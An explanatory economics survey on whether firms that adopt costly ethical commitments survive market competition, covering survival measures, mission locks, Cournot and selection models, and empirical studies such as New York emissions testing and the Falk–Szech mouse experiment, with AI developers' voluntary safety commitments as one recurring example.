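# Do firms with costly ethical commitments survive market competition?

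## What the question asks and how survival is measured

A *costly ethical commitment* is a declared restraint, beyond what the law requires, that lowers a firm's expected profit at least in the short run. Examples include a bank's refusal to lend to arms makers, a coffee roaster's pledge to pay growers more than the market price, and an artificial intelligence (AI) developer's promise to hold back any model it judges too dangerous to sell. Rivals without such a restraint can undercut the firm's prices or serve the customers it turns away, and economists, lawyers and business ethicists have long disagreed about whether such firms can last. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about words, because "the firm survived" and "the firm kept its promise" are separate claims that are easily confused.

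### What counts as a costly commitment

The definition leaves out restraint that pays for itself. If a supermarket cuts its packaging and saves more on cardboard than it spends on the redesign, a rival that cares only about profit would do the same. The relevant measure is a commitment's *net cost*, which is its cost minus what customers, employees and investors give back because of it. Suppose the coffee roaster pays £200,000 a year above the market price for beans. Customers who approve pay £120,000 more for the coffee, staff stay longer and save the roaster £30,000 in hiring, and a sympathetic lender takes £10,000 off the interest. The roaster is then left with a net cost of £40,000 a year, which is its disadvantage against its rivals. If customers had paid £170,000 more instead, the net cost would be −£10,000, and the premium to growers would be profitable marketing whatever the roaster's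 motives.

Firms rarely know these sums in advance, and they have reasons to present a sacrifice as good business, or the reverse. For example, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), a set of promises the US government obtained from leading AI companies, includes a promise of red-teaming, which means having people attack a system to find its flaws. The same passage describes red-teaming as essential for building successful products. To count that promise as costly, a researcher has to show which testing the companies would otherwise have skipped.

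The word "expected" covers promises that cost nothing in most years. If a company promises to withdraw a product that proves dangerous, and each year there is a one in ten chance that keeping the promise will cost £5 million, the expected cost is £500,000 a year, even though the company pays nothing in nine years out of ten. The company may keep such a promise for a long time at no cost, and that record is weak evidence of whether it will keep the promise in the first expensive year.

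Restraint that the law requires is compliance, and law-abiding rivals bear its cost too. Changes in the law can make voluntary conduct mandatory, or mandatory conduct voluntary. The companies behind the White House commitments meant them to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, at which point the same conduct would stop being voluntary. Executive Order 14179 of January 2025, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes, revoked the previous administration's federal AI safety requirements, so a company that continued to meet them was then doing so by choice.

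### Two kinds of survival

*Firm survival* means that the firm continues to trade as an independent business. *Commitment survival* means that the restraint is still in force and still changes what the firm does. A firm's refusal to sell to tobacco companies therefore does not survive once the firm stops making anything they would buy, even if the refusal is still on its website. Combining the two kinds of survival gives four outcomes, illustrated here with invented firms.

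| | The commitment survives | The commitment lapses |
|---|---|---|
| **The firm survives** | A family-owned roaster still pays growers its premium after thirty years. | A software company drops its ban on military customers after a bad year and goes on trading. |
| **The firm does not survive** | A multinational buys a soap maker, and the terms of sale keep the ban on animal testing in force. | A clothing maker that paid double the local wage goes bankrupt, and nobody takes up the practice. |

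Takeovers cause most of the confusion about whether a firm has survived. If a large food group buys a chocolate maker, keeps the brand and stops paying cocoa growers the premium that built its reputation, official statistics do not count this as the chocolate maker's death. Eurostat (2024), the European Union's statistical office, counts an enterprise death only when a combination of production factors (in effect the staff, premises and equipment) dissolves with no other enterprise involved, which excludes mergers and takeovers. It counts a "survival by take-over" only where the buyer set up a new legal unit specifically to take over the old one's factors of production. A business absorbed into an existing company therefore drops out of the count as neither a death nor, on the wording of the definition, a survival. Research on venture-backed start-ups often treats a large acquisition, like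 a stock market flotation, as a success.

The Kauffman Foundation, which studies entrepreneurship, has published a piece arguing that a firm's disappearance need not mean failure. Its author had been involved with several firms that no longer appear as entities, including one that had only changed its name and another that had gone through an acquisition. *Death is not a success* argues, by contrast, that most business exits are unsuccessful and that even a voluntary liquidation at retirement should be called a death. The two conflict less than they seem to, because the Kauffman piece is largely about firms that continue in another form, while *Death is not a success* is largely about firms that close.

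Under the definitions above, a takeover always ends the firm's survival, but what happens to its ethical commitment has to be checked separately. Jay Coen Gilbert and Bart Houlahan sold AND1, an American basketball clothing company that gave 5% of its profits to local charities and held its overseas suppliers to a code of conduct. According to Brown's *Acquisitions*, they then saw those practices quickly fall away. An investor would call the sale a success, but the founders saw it as a failure serious enough that they helped to start B Lab, the nonprofit behind the best-known ethical label for whole companies. Brown works for B Lab's British arm, so this account gives the founders' side.

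How a study treats such cases can change its results. *Business Dynamics in Europe*, an OECD working paper, compared Eurostat's figures with those of an earlier OECD project and found that results could shift considerably because of size thresholds and the difficulty of telling real exits from mergers, changes of owner or changes of legal form. Commitments are even harder to track. A closure has a date in a register, but a commitment often fades without anyone deciding to drop it. The law firm Michelmores calls this mission drift, a gradual loss of alignment between a firm's activities and its stated values.

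### Ways of binding a firm

Firms can bind themselves to a restraint in several ways, which differ mainly in who must consent to undoing them. The list below runs roughly from loosest to tightest.

A public promise is the least binding kind of commitment, because the managers who made it can withdraw it. However, *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, points out that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has treated failure to keep certain public promises as an unfair or deceptive practice. A firm that openly withdraws a promise before acting against it presumably faces less legal risk than one that breaks a promise it is still making. An AI developer's *safety framework*, its published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards, is a promise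 of this kind unless a law or contract backs it.

In certification, an outside body sets the standard and can withdraw the label. *B Corp certification* is the private label that B Lab grants to companies that pass its assessment. *Durability of the B Corp Certification* (Steiner, Faifman and colleagues, 2025) gives yearly fees of $1,000 to more than $50,000, depending on revenue, and a renewal cycle of two years until 2018 and three years since. A firm can drop the label by letting it lapse. After a takeover, a company that wants to stay certified independently of its new parent must, according to Brown, tell B Lab within 90 days and commit to recertifying within a year, or two years for the largest companies.

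A company charter is harder to alter, since shareholders have to vote on it. The best-known form is the *benefit corporation*, a for-profit company whose legal form requires directors to weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. It is distinct from the B Corp label, which is a private certificate, and a firm can have either without the other. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the benefit named in the charter. This duty is loose, because a decision satisfies it if it is informed and disinterested and some person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve of it. Only shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares (or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less) can sue to enforce the duty, and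 the intended beneficiaries cannot sue.

The charter thus restrains directors far more than it restrains owners who agree among themselves. To bind the owners as well, a firm needs a *mission lock*, a legal or ownership arrangement that stops the current managers or owners from dropping a commitment on their own. Alliance magazine reported that a taskforce set up under Britain's presidency of the G8 was considering the idea of letting a business "lock in" its social purpose. Michelmores describes two versions in British company law. One raises the vote needed to change the purpose clause from the usual 75% to as much as 90% or 95%. The other creates a golden share, whose holder has no financial stake but must approve any change to the mission. The chocolate company Tony's Chocolonely has a golden share.

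A contract lets an outside party go to court to enforce a commitment. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the deal included an independent board charged with protecting the brand's social mission. Such a contract binds a firm more tightly than an ordinary charter clause because the firm's shareholders cannot cancel it by vote. But it protects the commitment only as far as the other party is willing to enforce it, and the parties can always agree to change it.

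Ownership is more fundamental, because it determines who appoints the people who make all the other decisions. A *foundation-owned firm* is a business controlled by a self-governing foundation that has no owners of its own, so nobody would get rich by selling it. Cooperatives and mutuals belong to their members, who may be customers or workers. Members can vote for *demutualisation*, which converts the business into one owned by shareholders.

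An *industry code* is a set of restraints that competing firms adopt together. Its advantage over the earlier devices is that if all competitors bear the same cost, none gains an edge from it. It ranks this high because no single firm can rewrite the terms, but its place is the least secure in the order because a member can often leave or secretly cheat. Members are tempted to *free ride*, which means benefiting from others' restraint without bearing its cost. For example, a fishing company that ignores a shared catch limit benefits from the recovered fish stocks and also keeps its extra catch.

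Statute ranks highest, since only a legislature can repeal it, and it also binds those who would not agree to it. An executive order is much weaker because the next president can revoke it with a signature, as happened in January 2025. This ranking is based on how hard a restraint is to remove, and an unenforced statute may change less in practice than a promise its makers intend to keep.

### Hazard rates

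The basic measure of survival is the *hazard rate*, the chance that a firm still trading at the start of a period closes during it. If 1,000 firms face a constant hazard of 5% a year, 50 close in the first year and about 48 of the remaining 950 close in the second. With a hazard of *h* a year, the share still trading after *t* years is (1 − *h*)^*t*, so about 60% of these firms remain after a decade (0.95^10 ≈ 0.599). Small differences in the hazard compound, so about 54% would remain after a decade at 6% a year and about 48% at 7%.

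The hazard rate is easily confused with the yearly exit rate and the survival rate. A yearly exit rate, such as the one in Eurostat's *Enterprise death* (2021), divides the year's deaths by all active enterprises. A survival rate follows one cohort from birth. *What Matters More*, a paper on US Census Bureau data, notes that people who ask what percentage of businesses fail may mean either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *34.7 percent of business establishments born in 2013 were still operating* (2024) gives the survival rate for one American cohort. Over the ten years to 2023, that corresponds to an average hazard of about 10% a year for establishments, which are single business locations rather than whole firms. The hazard is usually higher for young businesses than for old ones, so a fair comparison has to match firms by age. A group of ethical firms founded fifty years ago should outlast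 a group of new shops even if ethics makes no difference.

Commitments, like firms, have a hazard rate, which is the share of those remaining that end each year. Suppose 5% of firms close each year and 8% of those that stay open drop their restraint. After ten years, 60% of the firms are still trading, but only 26% are trading with the restraint intact. This calculation assumes that the two risks are independent, and they may well not be. If firms drop a restraint when keeping it would put them out of business, they are counted as dropped commitments instead of closures. A low closure rate among committed firms would then be no evidence that firms can survive while keeping their commitments.

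### Traps in the evidence

Firms choose their commitments, so a difference in survival may be a *selection effect*, meaning that it comes from which firms joined and not from what membership did. A firm with patient owners and a comfortable margin can afford a strict code, and it would probably have outlived its rivals without one. Selection can also make commitments look worse for survival than they are, if struggling firms adopt a label in the hope of winning customers. Timing can bias the comparison too, because a company certified at age eight cannot have died at three. At a hazard of 5% a year, a third of the firms founded alongside it will have gone by then. Comparing certified firms with all firms founded in the same year therefore wrongly attributes those eight years of survival to the certificate. Better studies measure survival from the date of certification, compare joiners with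 closely similar firms that stayed out, or follow the same firm before and after certification.

*Survivorship bias* arises when a study looks only at the firms or promises that have lasted. Suppose 10 of 100 firms with a strict code last thirty years, compared with 30 of 100 firms without one. A researcher who visits the ten will find healthy businesses with loyal staff and may conclude that the code explains their success, even though firms with the code died more often. A study can avoid this bias by starting from every firm that ever made the commitment. Steiner and colleagues did this for the B Corp label, assembling data on 7,598 companies certified between 2007 and 2022, including 1,849 that had since left. They then looked up whether each company that left was still in business, had closed, or had merged or reorganised.

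Even that design tracks a firm's certification rather than its conduct. The soap maker Dr. Bronner's held the highest score B Lab had ever awarded, 206.7 (Los Angeles Times, 2023). In February 2025 it announced that it would not renew its certification, because its executives thought that certifying multinationals had compromised the standard (ASI Central, 2025). A database would list the company among the firms that left, although it left because it considered the standard too weak.

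Some commitments are too vague or too narrow to be broken. A promise to "act responsibly" can last indefinitely because no act clearly violates it. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), the first version of the White House commitments, from July 2023, covered only models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier, so a company that stayed slightly behind the leader could keep releasing models the commitments didn't cover. The September version instead used the company's own most advanced model as the threshold. It also matters who judges whether a commitment has been kept. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* objects that AI developers define what safety means, evaluate whether they have met their own standard and interpret the results. Finally, a *competitor-contingent commitment* applies only if rivals are behind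 or are taking comparable precautions, so the restraint can end without a breach when a less careful rival catches up.

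## How competition acts on a firm with higher costs

A coffee roaster that pays growers more than its rivals do, and recovers only part of the difference from customers, has to cover the rest from its owners' profit, its reserves or some advantage that its rivals lack. Economists have developed a good deal of theory about when each of these runs out.

### Selection by profit

The classic pessimistic argument compares a market with natural selection. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that an economist can predict which firms will last without knowing what their owners intend. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only cars still moving are on that road, though their drivers picked it by chance. Similarly, firms survive if they make a profit and disappear if they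 lose money, whatever the reasoning behind their decisions.

Friedman (1953) argued in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* that a business that behaves as if it were maximising its returns will prosper and gain the means to expand, while one that does not will shrink unless outsiders keep adding money. He concluded that economists may assume that firms maximise profit. On this view, a firm that turns away profitable customers on principle should shrink, just as one with a lazy manager would.

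Alchian's own version requires only that a firm make positive profits, which may fall well short of the maximum, by doing better than its actual competitors. A roaster with £40,000 in extra costs can outlast rivals that each waste £50,000. A firm with a strict code may also have lasted a century simply through luck. Alchian illustrated the role of luck with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off to toss coins and each pair stops once the players are level again. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years.

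Gary Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957) applied the argument to owners who knowingly give up money. An employer who refuses to hire from some group has a higher wage bill and so earns less profit. Unprejudiced firms have lower costs, and as they enter the market they push the price down until he has no profit left to give up. The same reasoning applies to an owner who refuses to hire children, because the effect depends on his costs and not his motives. Becker also argued, as Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) note in *The Morality of Markets*, that firms interested only in profit will cater to their customers' prejudices. Competition therefore erodes an owner's costly commitments unless customers will pay for them.

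### A worked example

A Cournot market shows how quickly this happens. Firms selling identical goods each choose how much to make, and the price settles where buyers take the total output, *Q*. Let the price be *P* = *a* − *bQ*. Each of the *n* firms has a unit cost of *c*, except one whose commitment raises its unit cost to *c* + *k*. Nobody pays that firm extra for this, so *k* is the commitment's net cost per unit.

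Each firm chooses the output that maximises its own profit, taking the others' output as given. This output equals its profit margin per unit divided by *b*. Adding up the outputs and solving for the price gives *P* = (*a* + *nc* + *k*)/(*n* + 1). The committed firm then sells (*a* − *c* − *nk*)/(*b*(*n* + 1)), and each rival sells (*a* − *c* + *k*)/(*b*(*n* + 1)). The table uses *a* = 100, *b* = 1, *c* = 40 and *k* = 10. Its last column shows what the committed firm would earn if it dropped the commitment and all the firms adjusted their output.

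| Firms in the market | Price | Committed firm's output | Each rival's output | Committed firm's profit | Its profit without the commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63.3 | 13.3 | 23.3 | 178 | 400 |
| 3 | 57.5 | 7.5 | 17.5 | 56 | 225 |
| 4 | 54.0 | 4.0 | 14.0 | 16 | 144 |
| 5 | 51.7 | 1.7 | 11.7 | 3 | 100 |
| 6 | 50.0 | 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 73 |

With a single rival, the firm loses more than half its potential profit but survives with its commitment intact. With five rivals, the price falls to the firm's unit cost of 50, and it sells nothing. It could still earn 73 by giving up the commitment. The owners will probably do so if they are free to, but if a mission lock prevents them, the firm will probably fail.

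If customers pay a premium of *w* for the committed firm's product, *k* − *w* replaces *k* in both formulas. With *w* = 6 the net cost is 4, so the firm sells 5.1 units in the market of six and doesn't have to stop producing until there are fifteen firms. With *w* = 10 it has no handicap. An equal cost advantage from better machinery or a better location would have the same effect.

Fixed costs make it harder for the committed firm to survive. Suppose every firm must also pay 50 for premises and equipment, however much it sells. The committed firm can cover this cost in a market of three firms, where it earns 56 before paying it, but not in a market of four, where it earns 16. The market has room for seven ordinary firms, so under free entry the committed firm leaves long before entry stops. How long it lasts in practice depends heavily on what keeps new firms out. The example assumes that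 firms ignore the future, but rivals that compete year after year may learn to keep prices up.

### Survivors that do not maximise profit

Even in theory, profit maximisers do not always win. Schaffer showed in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* (1989) that they can lose when firms have market power, because a firm may give up some profit in a way that hurts its rivals more. In the market above, two ordinary firms sell 20 units each and earn 400 each. If one raises its output to 25 while the other stays at 20, the price falls from 60 to 55. The larger firm's profit drops to 375 and its rival's to 300. If the less profitable firm is the one that fails, the larger firm has improved its chance of survival by reducing its own profit.

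This is of limited help to a firm with a costly restraint, because the restraint usually benefits its rivals. In the two-firm market, the commitment raises the other firm's profit from 400 to 544. But ethical owners may have another reason to compete aggressively. Dewatripont and Tirole consider owners who care about harm across the whole market, including the harm their rivals do. Such an owner benefits from every customer taken from a worse rival, so will accept a thinner margin. If prices can move freely and there are many unscrupulous firms, the ethical firm can end up with a larger market share than any one of them, provided it still covers its costs.

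A different objection concerns what firms do with their earnings. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) models a firm whose earnings fluctuate at random, whose owner decides how much to withdraw, and which goes bankrupt when its capital runs out. Each extra pound kept in the firm earns less than the one before, so an owner who wants the most valuable stream of dividends lets capital build up to a certain level and pays out everything above it. Because its capital never exceeds that level, a firm that maximises profit in this sense is certain to fail eventually, when a long enough run of losses uses the capital up.

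Firms that pay out less can have a better chance of survival. If an owner withdraws money at a steady rate below the firm's average earnings, its reserves tend to grow, and it has some chance of never failing. Investors will still finance such a firm if its return matches the market rate, and a good enough project can provide that return without paying out the maximum. Dutta and Radner conclude that if new firms are sufficiently varied, practically all those that survive for a very long time will not have maximised profit.

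Reserves protect these firms, but an ethical commitment reduces them. A firm that would earn £12 million in an average year and spends £4 million on its commitment has £8 million left. If it pays its owners £5 million a year, its reserves grow by £3 million a year on average, and it may last indefinitely. If it pays them the full £8 million, its reserves have no tendency to grow, and bad luck will eventually exhaust them. The model therefore suggests that committed firms may survive if their owners accept modest dividends. This conclusion has important limits, because a firm that is certain to fail may still last for centuries, and because the model leaves out takeovers, to which a firm with large reserves and a low payout could be especially exposed.

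### How owners come to give up a restraint

In the Cournot example, the owner's attachment to the commitment never changes, but Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, argues that competition weakens it. He treats ethical conduct as a normal good, meaning something people buy more of as their incomes rise. If one shoe manufacturer starts hiring children because they are cheaper and cuts its prices, its competitors have to match those prices. Their owners' incomes then fall, and the owners become less willing to pay for an all-adult workforce. Owners with some profit to spare may give up the commitment gradually, while those with none must hire children too or close.

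Price competition favours misconduct only when it lowers a firm's costs, as two kinds of bribery show. If a customs official takes a bribe to overlook part of a tariff, the importer's costs fall and it can undercut honest importers. Neither party has any reason to go to the police. If the official instead demands a bribe for a permit that the importer was already entitled to, the importer's costs rise and it has a reason to complain.

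Shleifer extends the argument to competition for investors and staff. During the technology bubble, companies that inflated their reported earnings could raise capital more cheaply, and some young firms needed that cheaper capital to survive. Universities that earn money from commercial sport or research can use it to attract better professors. His five examples, which also include high executive pay, illustrate how competition can encourage such conduct, but he does not measure how much of it competition caused.

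Shleifer expects moral pressure to work mainly on firms with *rents*, meaning profits above what they need to stay in business. Protesters can push Nike to stop using child labour because its brand earns rents, but a subcontractor competing only on price has no such profits to give up. He is still optimistic about the long run, because competition makes societies richer and richer people are willing to pay more for ethical conduct, both as customers and through governments that enforce the law. He also thinks that growing wealth improves people's ideas of what is ethical. But these changes happen across whole societies over decades, and by his account a subcontractor that refuses to hire children today cannot survive by waiting for them.

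### When stronger competition makes no difference

Dewatripont and Tirole reach a more surprising conclusion: under certain conditions, the strength of competition has no effect on how ethically a firm behaves. In their model each firm chooses a price and a level of ethics, *a*. A higher level brings a social benefit *W*(*a*) per unit sold, and the owner gives this benefit a weight of *α* relative to profit. It also affects the unit cost, *c*(*a*), and the buyer's satisfaction. They write *φ*(*a*) for the amount by which the ethical level makes the product less attractive to buyers, expressed in money, so an increase in ethics lowers *φ* if buyers approve of it. The firm raises its ethical level until

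*α W*′(*a*) = *c*′(*a*) + *φ*′(*a*),

where the primes denote the effect of a small increase in *a*. The left side is what the owner gains per unit in moral terms and the right side is what it costs. The number of rivals appears on neither side.

This is because two effects cancel out. In a more competitive market, customers are quicker to leave a firm whose ethical restraint makes its product worse or more expensive, so the restraint loses the firm more sales. But competition also shrinks the margin on each sale, so the firm loses less money with each customer who leaves. In the Cournot example, an owner who values the restraint at 12 per unit will pay 10 for it with either one rival or four, while an owner who values it at 8 won't pay even with one.

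Dewatripont and Tirole disagree with Shleifer largely about what happens when owners get poorer. They assume that an owner's moral valuation of each unit stays the same as profits fall, while Shleifer assumes that owners become less willing to pay for ethical conduct as their income falls. Shleifer's assumption seems more plausible for a family that lives off one business, and Dewatripont and Tirole's seems more plausible for shareholders with small stakes in hundreds of companies.

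The result depends on three conditions. Owners must judge their conduct by its consequences, so that the same harm done to twice as many people counts double. The cost of behaving better must rise in proportion to output. Prices must be free to move, so that a firm can compensate customers for a restraint they dislike.

Many ethical commitments arguably don't meet the condition about consequences, because they rule out certain actions at any scale. An owner who follows such a rule weighs its total cost against the fixed importance they give it, so more competition can make the rule easier to keep. In the table, the commitment costs the firm 222 in profit when there are two firms but only 128 when there are four. An owner willing to give up 150 to follow the rule would drop it with two firms and keep it with four. Dewatripont and Tirole find that the effect depends on the source of the competition.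 New entrants that shrink each firm's sales make rules cheaper to keep, while changes that increase each firm's sales make them more expensive.

In some countries, regulators set the prices that taxis, notaries and doctors charge. Firms in such markets can compete for customers only through the service they offer, including how ethical it is. Competition therefore improves conduct when customers want ethical service and worsens it when they want something unethical, such as an easy opioid prescription or a false sick note. In the latter case, a higher fixed fee also worsens conduct, because it makes each customer worth more to the firm.

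The other obstacle is the need to break even, which matters most for firms with costly commitments. With five rivals in the Cournot market, the owner who values the restraint at 12 would still like to pay for it, but the price no longer covers the firm's cost. Dewatripont and Tirole show that where customers prefer less ethical conduct, intense competition pulls every firm, including nonprofits, towards the standard of the least ethical profit-seeking firm. One such firm entering a market of nonprofits is enough to start this "race to the ethical bottom". Restraint survives if workers or investors pay for it by accepting lower wages or returns. Dewatripont and Tirole propose protecting highly ethical suppliers from intense competition with profit-seeking ones, while leaving general competition policy unchanged.

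Ponthière and Stevens (2024), in *The Morality of Markets. A Critique*, think this exception is too large for the main result to be reassuring. In their numerical example, customers value ethics and two firms compete, but only one has an owner with a conscience. Customer demand alone would support an ethical level of 1, which is what the other owner's firm provides. The conscientious owner's firm chooses 1.75 while it has profit to spare. As competition intensifies and the firm struggles to break even, its level falls to 1.57, then 1.34 and finally 1.11. The firm stays in business throughout, but competition removes nearly all of the restraint that came from its owner's conscience.

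Even restraint that customers would pay for is at risk if they can't tell which firms practise it. Baland and Ferroni (2026), in *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, assume that buyers know only the average standard in an industry, as they might with child labour in clothing. A firm that improves its conduct then bears the whole cost, while the benefit to its reputation is spread across all the firms in the industry. Suppose that customers would pay 12 more for a restraint that costs 10. If they can see which firm practises it, that firm gains 2. If they see only the average of five firms, the firm's restraint raises what they will pay it by just 2.4, so it loses 7.6. The loss grows with the number of competitors, which is one reason for labels that identify individual firms.

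### "Someone else will do it anyway"

Owners who abandon an ethical restraint often say that keeping it would have changed nothing. Dewatripont and Tirole call this the replacement logic, and cite its use by arms exporters, companies that bribe officials, and farmers who say that without cages their country would import cheaper and crueller meat. It assumes that owners care about consequences, that they can't act ethically without losing market share, and that buyers want the unethical version. In their model, owners who accept this logic still behave no worse under stronger competition if prices are flexible, because a price cut can keep the customers whom the restraint would otherwise drive away.

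The excuse is stronger when prices are fixed. Suppose that two clinics charge the same regulated fee, make £10 on each patient and have 50 patients each, all of whom prefer a doctor who prescribes opioids freely. If both clinics are strict, either can gain £500 by becoming lax and taking the other's patients. Its owner will refrain only if keeping all 100 patients under strict prescribing is worth more than £500 to her. If the other clinic is already lax, however, staying strict costs her £500 and protects nobody, because her patients go to the other clinic. Two lax clinics are therefore always a stable outcome, while two strict ones are stable only if both owners value strict prescribing that much. An owner with the same values may be strict or lax depending on what her rival does.

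In most markets, rivals replace only part of the sales that a firm gives up. If one of the *n* firms in the Cournot market stops selling, the others make up a fraction (*n* − 1)/*n* of the lost sales, and the rest disappear because the price rises. Rivals therefore replace half of the lost sales in a market of two firms and five-sixths in a market of six. The excuse becomes more accurate as the number of firms grows, but it is never entirely true. The calculation assumes that rivals can expand at constant cost. Where they lack the skills, capacity or licences to expand, a refusal prevents more of the harm.

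## Tests of whether competition drives out ethical conduct

A fair test of these theories needs markets that differ in how much competition firms face but are otherwise alike. Such markets are rare, so researchers have relied on local differences in the number of rivals, on a sudden change in what hospitals could earn, and on experiments with paid volunteers. Most of this work measures conduct, and much less of it measures whether the better-behaved firms survive.

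### Car inspections in New York

New York State requires emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to perform them at a fixed price, about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. A garage earns little from the test, but a satisfied owner may come back for repairs. The garages can therefore compete by being lenient, like the two clinics with a regulated fee.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million car tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. It counted each station's rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, and compared pass rates after adjusting for each car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Each extra rival was associated with a rise of 0.09 percentage points in the pass rate. Since 7% of cars failed on average, this is equivalent to passing roughly one in every hundred cars that should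 have failed. The first rival had about three times this effect, and later ones had less.

Better car condition probably doesn't explain why pass rates are higher where garages have more rivals. A mechanic can pass a faulty car by wiping the fault codes from its computer, which then shows its self-checks as incomplete until someone has driven the car for a while. The state allowed two incomplete checks on cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one on newer cars, so the trick worked better on the older ones. An extra rival raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 percentage points and that of the newer cars by almost nothing. If the cars' condition explained the increase, the newer cars would probably show it too.

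A second check used stations run by police forces, universities and utilities, which test only their own vehicles and so can't lose customers to nearby garages. Bennett and colleagues expected these stations not to be more lenient where rivals were close, and report that they were not. But by their estimates, the pass rate at these stations fell by about 0.8 points with each neighbour, when it should have stayed level. Areas with many garages may therefore differ in ways that the controls miss. Garages also choose where to open, and Bennett and colleagues accept that their results can't definitively establish cause.

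New garages had the most reason to cheat, because 40% of them closed within a year and another 34% in the year after. Their pass rates rose about four times as much with each additional rival as those of established garages. But with no rivals nearby, their pass rate was almost a full percentage point lower. On these estimates, a new garage was more lenient than an established one only if it had at least five rivals nearby, and only about 6% of garages had that many.

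The law requires strict testing, so it isn't a costly ethical commitment in the full sense, but light enforcement made it similar to one. In 2010 the state revoked the licences of 66 stations and suspended those of 109. Failing a car made its owner 11% less likely to return the next year. Even so, strict garages survived in competitive places. Of the stations with at least one rival nearby, 9.1% were among the strictest tenth in the state, compared with 10.9% of those with none. Bennett and colleagues compared pass rates, not closures, so it is unclear whether strict garages closed sooner or relaxed their standards.

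### Nonprofit hospitals with for-profit neighbours

A nonprofit hospital has no owners to pay, so it should be freer than a for-profit business to put other aims before revenue. In 1990 California began paying large extra sums to hospitals that treated a disproportionate share of poor patients. Duggan (2002), in *Hospital Market Structure and the Behavior of Not-For-Profit Hospitals*, used this change to see which nonprofits responded to the financial incentive. Those with many for-profit hospitals nearby responded significantly more than those with few, and differences in financial constraints did not explain the gap. In the working-paper version, Duggan also reported that nonprofits' governing boards varied between areas in a way consistent with for-profit rivals making nonprofits more profit-oriented.

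The finding agrees with Dewatripont and Tirole's prediction that profit-seeking firms pull nonprofits towards their own standard. But the payments rewarded hospitals for treating poor patients, which many people would consider part of a nonprofit hospital's purpose. Duggan measured how closely hospitals attend to revenue. Whether that attention improves or worsens their conduct depends on what the payer rewards. For-profit companies may also have chosen areas where the nonprofits already behaved commercially.

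### Employers who hire few women

The most direct test of firm survival concerns prejudice against women, a preference that most people would condemn. In *Competition and Gender Prejudice*, Weber and Zulehner (2014) used linked employer-employee records on Austrian start-ups to test Becker's prediction that competition drives out employers who discriminate. The records do not show prejudice, so they inferred it from a low share of women employees compared with the industry average.

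Weber and Zulehner found that start-ups with the lowest shares of women closed about 18 months sooner than those with a median share. Highly discriminatory firms that survived hired more women over time. Competition thus shortened the lives of some firms and weakened the preference for discrimination in others.

Becker's reasoning also applies to ethical firms, because it doesn't depend on the owner's motive. If competition hurts firms that refuse to hire women, it should also hurt firms that refuse to hire children, provided the cost is similar and nobody compensates them for it. The comparison probably overstates the danger to ethical firms, because they can advertise their restraint to customers and staff who approve of it. Few employers could do that with a refusal to hire women, though some may have had customers who preferred to deal with men.

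The main weakness is the measure of prejudice, because a firm may employ few women for other reasons. A start-up's founder may recruit only through friends, for example, and such careless recruitment could itself shorten the firm's life. Also, if prejudice elsewhere made women cheaper to hire for the same work, the firms with the most women should have had the lowest costs and lasted longest, yet they lasted no longer than the median firm. Moderate differences in cost may have little effect on survival, and competition may mainly penalize the firms with the highest costs.

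### The mouse experiment

Competition might change conduct by straining a firm's finances or by weakening people's scruples. The two are hard to separate in field studies, but an experiment can isolate the effect on scruples. In the best-known experiment, Armin Falk and Nora Szech let participants in Bonn choose between money and the life of a laboratory mouse. The mice were surplus animals that would otherwise have died, and the researchers kept the ones participants saved. *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013) reports a reduction in moral concerns as the main result.

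In one experiment, some participants decided alone whether to take €10 and let a mouse die, and 46% took the money. Others played ten rounds in pairs, as a buyer and a seller bargaining over how to split €20. If they agreed on a split, a mouse died. Of the sellers, 72% were willing to let a mouse die for €10 or less.

Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, objected that the experiment had labelled its market and non-market conditions the wrong way round. They argued that the individual choice was the real market condition, because shoppers usually face a fixed price and decide alone whether to pay it, as with fair-trade chocolate. They also pointed out that almost the same share of mice died in both conditions, 45.9% and 47.7%.

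Falk and Szech answered that a deal needs two willing people. If 45.9% of individuals would let a mouse die for €10, only about 21% of random pairs (0.459²) would contain two such people, so the observed 47.7% was a large increase. Breyer and Weimann replied that a pair can also agree if one person wants €5 and the other €15. They are right that 21% is too low a benchmark. The correct one must lie between 21% and 71%, where 71% is the share of pairs with at least one person willing to accept €10 or less. Because 47.7% falls within that range, the number of dead mice can't settle the argument unless we also know how much each person would have demanded.

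Another objection was that the two versions differed in several ways, including the number of rounds. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) tested this by varying the market and the number of rounds separately. Their participants in Zurich could share up to 20 Swiss francs or let the experimenters donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. The table shows the percentage who would give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

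| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Deciding alone** | 41.2 | 69.4 |
| **Bargaining in a market** | 41.8 | 74.5 |

The difference between the top left and bottom right figures almost exactly matches Falk and Szech's result, but nearly all of it comes from the number of rounds. Both teams classified people by the lowest price they accepted in any round, so ten rounds gave each person ten chances to accept a low price. When people were classified by their median price instead, the ten-round figures were about 57% both with and without a market.

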